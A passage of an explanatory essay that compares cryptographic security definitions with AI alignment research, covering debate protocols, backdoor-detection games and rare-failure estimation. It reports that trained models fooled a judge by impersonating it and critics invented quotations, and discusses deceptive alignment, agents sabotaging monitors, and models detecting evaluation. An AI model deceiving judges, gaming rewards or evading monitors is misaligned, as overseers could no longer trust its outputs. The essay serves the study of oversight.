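A debate about prime numbers, adapted from one of their examples, shows how this can settle a large question with a small check. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. At each turn she must split her total between the two halves of the current range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

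| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 15 is prime, and it isn't. If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong too, so Bob can always dispute a false count. If she had said six and split it correctly every time, he would have had no false count to dispute. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate would take 200 turns, and the judge would still test a single number.

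The general theorem follows the same pattern. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. A judge who sees one argument x can answer those in NP, where the answer is yes if there is an x that convinces the judge. If Bob can reply, the answer is yes if there is an x that convinces the judge whatever y Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever", and every problem in PSPACE can be written as a polynomially long chain of these. So for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. This theorem is much easier to prove than Shamir's, and it still holds when the judge consults a black box, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes.

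### Where the analogy fails

Irving and colleagues said these results were only analogies. The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never gets the final question wrong, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A person may also be unable to follow the debate, for instance if it concerns one lemma in a thousand-page proof.

The theorem also describes optimal play, which training is not guaranteed to reach. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach it, and that both models would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They based this hope on a central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said experiments would have to settle whether this is true in a given setting.

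Debate can fail even when the judge is perfect. Suppose n is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and Alice claims that n is prime. Bob runs a primality test, which shows that she is wrong without revealing the factors. Alice defends her claim by splitting the numbers between 1 and n into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring n. If he picks a range at random, she splits it into ten more, and if they continue this way, he will almost certainly end up disputing a number that isn't a factor. Alice can do this without knowing the factors herself.

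This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after running debates between people. The liar here relies on the hardness of factoring, which also protects the honest user of a cipher. Bob could win this debate by showing the judge the primality test, if the rules let him. But other questions may have no such shortcut, and then the judge sees only that Bob failed to find a flaw, which is also what happens when there isn't one.

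### Making Alice write everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the requirements for debate. In their "doubly-efficient" version, the honest side must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must also be able to decide using very few human judgements.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her argument step by step, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the argument calls for human judgement. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice wins if every step is right, whatever Bob does, but if the conclusion is wrong, Bob can redo the steps until he finds a mistake. For an argument of T steps, each model does about T log T work, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

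People don't all give the same answer, so a second version uses probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a ¾ chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to ¾.

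This version needs the conclusion to be fairly insensitive to small errors. If every such probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ for some constant K, and the number of human judgements then grows with K². It is constant if K is, but the constant is enormous. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Like the asymptotic theorems about ciphers, the result shows that something is possible without showing that anyone can afford it. (A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

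Alice can no longer win the debate about n, because she would have to write out a far too long list of possible factors. But an honest Alice has to write everything down too, so the method covers only questions that have a complete argument people can check and a model can write out in full. The theorem also assumes that the models can predict human judgements accurately. "Correct" means whatever patient people would conclude after checking every step, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as correct.

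### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates that follow a single branch of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim. Alice scores more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

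Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same one level down, he is off by about one point. She also earns little for her original claim, because that payment depends on Bob's estimate of it, and he knows that one of the ten parts is false.

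An honest Alice needs an argument that still holds when a few of its parts are in doubt. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, two of the eight, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to destroy the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

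The main theorem shows that if Alice has a stable argument with d levels and knows the answer to every smaller claim in it, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any Alice, some Bob can limit her average earnings to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. Developers could therefore use Alice's earnings to check whether training had worked.

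The second half doesn't require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting arguments. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Despite the paper's title, obfuscated arguments are still a problem, but they now lead the protocol to reject some true answers instead of accepting false ones.

Bob also has to do more work than Alice. The bound on his extra computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten. The whole bound is divided by η², and η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1) for the result to be meaningful.

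An earlier version of the paper had an error in this theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### Doing without the second model

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. They looked for proofs with a single prover that still work when the argument relies on human judgement.

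Nobody can do this for every argument. If a conclusion depends on thousands of human answers and changes when any one of them does, the verifier has to check them all. But people make mistakes, so such a fragile conclusion isn't very reliable anyway. Chen and colleagues assume that the conclusion stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change. One of their protocols then needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, which for ε = 1% is some multiple of 100. Another protocol needs only one query, but it requires the black box to be a polynomial of low degree, which does have a value at x = 5. A database could meet that requirement, but a person is unlikely to.

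Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove it correct to a verifier through an interactive proof. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 77 and 21 is 7, and add that 7 = 4 × 21 − 77. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 77 and 21 must also divide 4 × 21 − 77, which is 7, so none can be larger than 7.

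Soundness is a property of the verifier here, so it holds against any model, including a badly trained or deceptive one. Training affects only completeness, which is how often the model proves a correct answer on typical questions. This is the closest AI research has come to the kind of guarantee cryptographers have, but it covers only problems that already have interactive proofs, such as arithmetic, and nobody has one for whether a contract is fair.

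### Experiments with untrained debaters

The 2018 paper included one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

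Debates in natural language became possible only as language models improved. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But the debaters could quote the story, so some of the gain may have come from showing the judge the evidence. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and coding. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

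*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its debates, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper compares this with consultancy, where the first model defends its solution and there is no critic. With three of five pairs of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference with the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, but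 this is easy to test before relying on a judge.

People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies in five experiments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that argued for one answer didn't help. In the best setup, a weighted vote among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

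These gains are smaller than they sound. The experiment was designed so that about half the people would start with a false belief about the topic, and they chose between only two answers, so 57.6% is not much better than chance. Results with model judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar model judges discussed a case, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, contrary to what the central claim about lying would suggest. In more varied panels, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer.

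### Training with debate

The models in all these experiments hadn't been trained against the judge. The proposal was to train them with debate, which gives them many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that was never updated.

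In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and rewarded the model if it rated the final answer correct. The model soon learned to fool the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge remained about as good at recognising right answers, and accuracy held up as training went on. This matters more than the improvement in peak accuracy, which was small:

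| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

But the result depended on a word limit. In early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think models trained with debate will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. A similar study by Wells and colleagues, published around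 the same time, found that accuracy rose but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

The word limit blocks a trick somebody had already noticed, as the repairs to the 1979 card deal did. Semantic security covers every efficient adversary, whereas a training run tests only the strategies one model happened to find against one judge.

### A safety case based on debate

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

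1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate occasional errors.

The theorems about debate are relevant to the second claim, but only for questions that meet their conditions and only if the judge is reliable. The first claim is hard to check because an agent that never tries certain arguments during training, or deliberately avoids them, could seem to have reached its best play when it hasn't. The sketch therefore needs a guarantee that training explores enough strategies, and no one yet knows how to provide it. Elasky and colleagues describe their experiments as a test of a narrower claim that the safety case also needs, which is that debate gives a weak judge a more accurate picture of which answers are right.

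## What a comparable definition for AI alignment would need

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including in situations its developers never tested. Nobody has defined it as exactly as Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy. Their work had five main parts, and alignment researchers have a rough candidate for each:

| Part | In encryption | Closest candidate in alignment |
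|---|---|---|
| A limited adversary | any polynomial-time eavesdropper | an attacker who must plant a backdoor for a random trigger |
| A measure of failure | advantage over guessing | the probability of a catastrophic output |
| An unproved assumption | recognising squares modulo n is hard | surprising behaviour always has a short explanation |
| A game that matches the goal | telling two encryptions apart | telling a backdoor trigger from a normal input |
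| A construction | bits hidden as squares and non-squares | an AI system with a proof about a model of the world |

In encryption, theorems connect all five. The alignment candidates come from several separate projects, and no theorem connects them.

### A backdoor with a random trigger

In alignment, it isn't obvious who the adversary is. One worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. Such a model would resemble a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger.

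Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this idea into a game much like the indistinguishability game. It starts with a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
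3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. She has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs. This definition requires the defender to succeed at telling two things apart, whereas in the encryption game it is the attacker who tries to do so.

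The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, he could make f output 1 only on the trigger, and f* output 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, she would have a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, and she would be given an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so she could only guess which function she had.

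### How the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, her chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the one half she gets by guessing.

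For example, suppose the class contains every possible table of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An attacker who starts with a random table and flips one answer gets another table that is just as likely, so the defender can't do better than guess.

If the attacker can change only one input in a million, the defender can run the function on about 200,000 random inputs and use only those answers to predict its answer on the suspect input. The chance that her sample includes an input the attacker changed is at most 20%. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote contradicts the function's answer, she reports a backdoor. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the bounds in the proof give her about a 98.5% chance of winning.

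The prediction step in this proof takes exponential time. But if an efficient program can learn the functions from examples, the defender can use that program instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, because a defender can sometimes win without learning the function.

A decision tree, for example, checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 15 with probability 1/2¹⁵, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 3% of inputs end up at depth 15 or more.

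Suppose a backdoor may change the tree's output on at most one in 2³⁰ inputs, or about one in a billion. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were shallower than depth 15, that would be too many inputs, so at least one must be at depth 15 or more. It is probably the leaf in the backdoored tree, because the trigger was a random input to the original tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and report a backdoor if the leaf is that deep, and she will be wrong at most about 3% of the time.

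For richer classes, standard cryptographic assumptions imply general limits on what anyone can find by inspecting or filtering a model.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with deceptive alignment is flawed because the trigger need not be drawn at random. It could be whatever the model uses to recognise that training is over. They also distrust the defence based on learning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

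They have more hope for "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer, as the leaf test does, but they have few examples. For logical formulas, one obvious defence is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. It has a backdoor on a single input, but on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight, so no combination is unusual.

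A better game would limit the attacker to what training can produce, but nobody knows how to describe that limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats predicting the behaviour of powerful AI systems as an open problem. It says the best guesses combine extrapolation from current models with calculations of optimal play, for agents with either unlimited or limited computing power.

### Failures too rare to see

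Encryption users can reduce the chance of failure by choosing a longer key, but alignment has no equivalent. Guarantees of good behaviour based on learning theory usually cover a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. UK AISI points out that the theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, while a sufficiently advanced model might control on which inputs they occur.

Suppose a coding agent does a million tasks, and a theorem guarantees that at most ten go wrong. That would be an excellent record if the failures were random bugs, but the theorem also allows ten deliberate bugs in the software that monitors the agent, which could be a disaster.

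Even random failures are hard to measure when they are rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is a random input, M is the model, and C is a test that outputs 1 if the model's output shows the behaviour in question. If the probability is 10⁻⁹, a million random tests will find the behaviour only about one time in a thousand. The usual result is zero, which is also what you'd see if the probability were 10⁻²⁰. But a model that answers a billion questions a day would show the behaviour about once a day.

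The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano now heads, wants to estimate such probabilities from a model's weights, using what it calls heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced the idea. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, a reasonable first estimate is that both fail at once one time in a million. If somebody then points out that the safeguards share a power supply, you revise the estimate. Mathematicians often reason like this, but nobody has a formal system for checking such arguments.

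The presumption of independence can fail in language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises a method that makes a model's internal activations uncorrelated and then treats them as independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and the method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events. The paper's alternative splits a rare event into a series of likelier steps, so that a probability of 10⁻⁹, for example, becomes the product of nine probabilities of 1/10.

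In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any kind of computation, some "mechanistic" estimator should be at least as good as random sampling. An estimator is mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling estimates the overall average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start by presuming that the two scores are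 equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 checked numbers then add only their own scores to the total, which moves the estimated average from 0 to 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

For a deceptive model, this difference could be crucial. Good behaviour on the inputs you tested would count only for those inputs.

ARC has made such estimators work for some simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers wide networks with random weights. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with the input distribution and calculates statistics such as means and variances layer by layer. It estimates the expected output more efficiently than sampling does, without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the base case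 of a proof by induction.

The remaining step is to handle trained networks, whose weights aren't random. ARC hopes to watch a model's training, identify each new structure as it forms, and use it to correct the estimator. According to the June account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the difficulties of finding explanations and using them to estimate rare failures or detect anomalies.

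### Assuming that explanations exist

Goldwasser and Micali assumed that a problem was computationally hard, and its hardness protected the honest user. In alignment, hardness often works against the people overseeing an AI system, because it can hide a flaw in a dishonest debater's argument or a backdoor in a model. They need the opposite kind of assumption, that they can find out what they need to know.

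The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a candidate that builds on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output.

A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs (2²⁰) that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

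Some circuits do have no matches. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no matches, it has some structure that explains why, and that someone could describe this structure briefly. Formally, for circuits with 3n bits and inputs ending in n zeros, there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads the circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

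- if the circuit has no matches, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept it
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

These conditions resemble completeness and soundness in an interactive proof, but the soundness is much weaker, since the verifier may accept some circuits that do have matches. If the 99% were raised to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a problem in NP has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

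In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed neural networks as another test case. They proved that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. This makes such networks a good baseline for deciding what counts as a coincidence.

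The evidence for the conjecture is much weaker than the evidence that factoring is hard. Mathematicians have usually found reasons for surprising facts, but people have had little time to attack the formal version of the conjecture. It also implies only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls it very likely that computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC also needs finding an explanation to be not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below 50%.

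### What would the game be equivalent to?

No equivalence theorem like the one for encryption connects the backdoor game to what users want. The game assumes that the original function f is fully cooperative, so a defender could win every time even if f itself were harmful.

An equivalence theorem would need an exact statement of the goal. In its June account, ARC seeks a mathematical function, even an impractically slow one, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The account's author considers this the most neglected part of ARC's plan and suggests relying on the user's later judgement for hard questions. But a model could then score well by influencing the user, so the definition would have to distinguish improving the world from making the user think it has improved.

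Goldwasser and Micali avoided listing every harmful leak by comparing an eavesdropper who has the ciphertext with one who doesn't. A definition of alignment couldn't likewise require that an AI system make no noticeable difference, because people use it to change something.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies agreement instead. It gives upper and lower bounds on how long people and AI agents take to reach approximate agreement when they communicate about several objectives. A lower bound is valuable because it can rule out a whole range of methods at once. But these results cover agents capable of collaborating, and they don't provide a test for whether a model is only pretending to agree.

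Another option is to choose a narrower goal, as Dwork did with differential privacy. A developer could define one catastrophic behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring program, and require its probability to be below 10⁻⁹. This requirement is exact, but a model could meet it and still do harm in other ways.

A broader idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to notice when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. This would deal with both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. But ARC wrote in its June account that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

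### Guaranteed safe AI

Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that met their definition. The closest proposal in alignment is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which calls for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee combines a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must or must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

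For example, suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The specification is that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below 70. According to the world model, one dose lowers it by 30 to 50 points. The system gives a dose only when the reading is above 130, and waits for the full effect before giving another. A verifier can easily prove that the level stays above 80 by subtracting the largest possible drop from 130.

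If the patient goes running and her blood sugar falls by another 40 points, it could drop to about 40. The proof is still correct, but the world model doesn't include exercise. The proposal requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and to overestimate the danger where feasible. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world.

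Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the most serious risks. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that models of complicated things like human biology aren't accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the real world. The Bluetooth proof failed because it described a slightly different protocol from the one in real devices, and a model of how an AI system affects society would leave out far more.

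Work in 2026 has made the proposal more concrete but hasn't answered this objection. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn a predictive model of their environment while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents would measure and correct departures from the specification as they work. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and later updates may preserve them.

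The approach is promising for a device like an insulin pump, because engineers know which quantities matter and what counts as a failure. Applying it to a general assistant that writes code and gives advice would require a specification of harm, which nobody knows how to write.

### No secret key

Alice's secret key gives her an advantage even over an eavesdropper with far more computers. People overseeing an AI system have no comparable secret, and the system may be more capable than they are. Limiting the system to polynomial time doesn't solve this, because the people also have limited time and may be much slower. Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check a strong prover's claims, but only on exactly stated problems. Debate is an attempt to extend this to questions that need human judgement.

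The nearest thing to a secret key might be the developers' record of training the model. They have the training data and can save intermediate versions of the model, while the defender in the backdoor game gets only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender also learns how the attacker made the function. ARC's plan to monitor training relies on the same advantage. Nobody has proved that this information is enough, and it doesn't come with a fast method for using it, as a secret key does.

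### Is the adversarial comparison right?

Some researchers think security is the wrong model for alignment. Quintin Pope made this case in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone. He argued that security is hard because intelligent attackers search for flaws, which gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't do. If a training method produces good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't search for ways to land in the other 1%.

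Pope's argument is convincing about gradient descent, but less so about a trained model that can reason about its own situation. Christiano argues that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid being caught. He writes that current models can already detect when developers are evaluating them. If he is right, training could create an adversary that wasn't there at the start.

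Other researchers expect developers to make AI safe mainly by finding problems and fixing them. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI describes safety as a science in which it learns from gradual deployment as well as from theoretical principles. There is some evidence for this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, judged most current language models fairly well aligned, though he was still very worried about future ones. But a reader who replied to Christiano's 2026 post thought recent models had caused cybersecurity incidents at similar rates, despite large differences in how much their developers had invested in alignment.

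Trial and error works best when failures are visible and people can recover from them. An AI system that hides its failures, or causes an irreversible one, would be much harder to correct this way.

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so he thinks they will probably work in principle, though developers may still apply them badly. He regards ARC as a backup plan with about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Including smaller benefits, he expects its work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

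Some researchers who want more theory still value experiments. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high confidence in alignment will require both formal guarantees and observations. It also expresses the hope that some concept will do for AI security what entropy did for information theory. Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, also combines theory with experiments. It has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving.

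Cryptographers have also joined this work. Goldwasser and her collaborator Neekon Vafa have both studied backdoors in AI models, and Vafa now also works with ARC researchers.

These researchers still disagree about how hard the problem is. In an August 2026 debate (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*), Yudkowsky told Irving that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving strongly disagreed.

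### What AI theorem proving adds

AI theorem provers need an exact statement to prove. A conjecture from ARC shows how much they can help and where that help ends. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) wanted a formal substitute for "mechanistic" so that AI systems could search for suitable estimators.

Hilton and colleagues added up an estimator's squared errors as it uses more computation. With random sampling, the average squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so sampling's total squared error is infinite. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the total finite, and found estimators that did so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of possible inputs that satisfy a random logical formula.

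The researchers had worked on the topic for about six months when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture for programs that consult a random oracle, and makes the main version very likely false. It does not rule out the weaker matching sampling principle.

The formal substitute had another problem, which could be shown without a difficult proof. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often beat random sampling in the same way, but they aren't mechanistic. A search for estimators with a finite total could therefore have found non-mechanistic ones.

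The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now consider it a strategic mistake, because AI systems were likely to be able to solve this kind of formal problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

Theorem provers can still help with definitions by finding loopholes. ARC's first attempt at the no-coincidence conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could satisfy it by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation of why the circuit behaved that way. A good prover might find a loophole like this in minutes, and researchers could then change the definition. They would still have to decide whether the new version described what they wanted.

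Some conjectures may be impossible to settle even with a perfect prover. ARC suspects that if its no-coincidence conjecture is true, no one can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. Researchers might still find a verifier that works well in practice, but they would have to rely on it without a proof, as cryptographers rely on the hardness of factoring.
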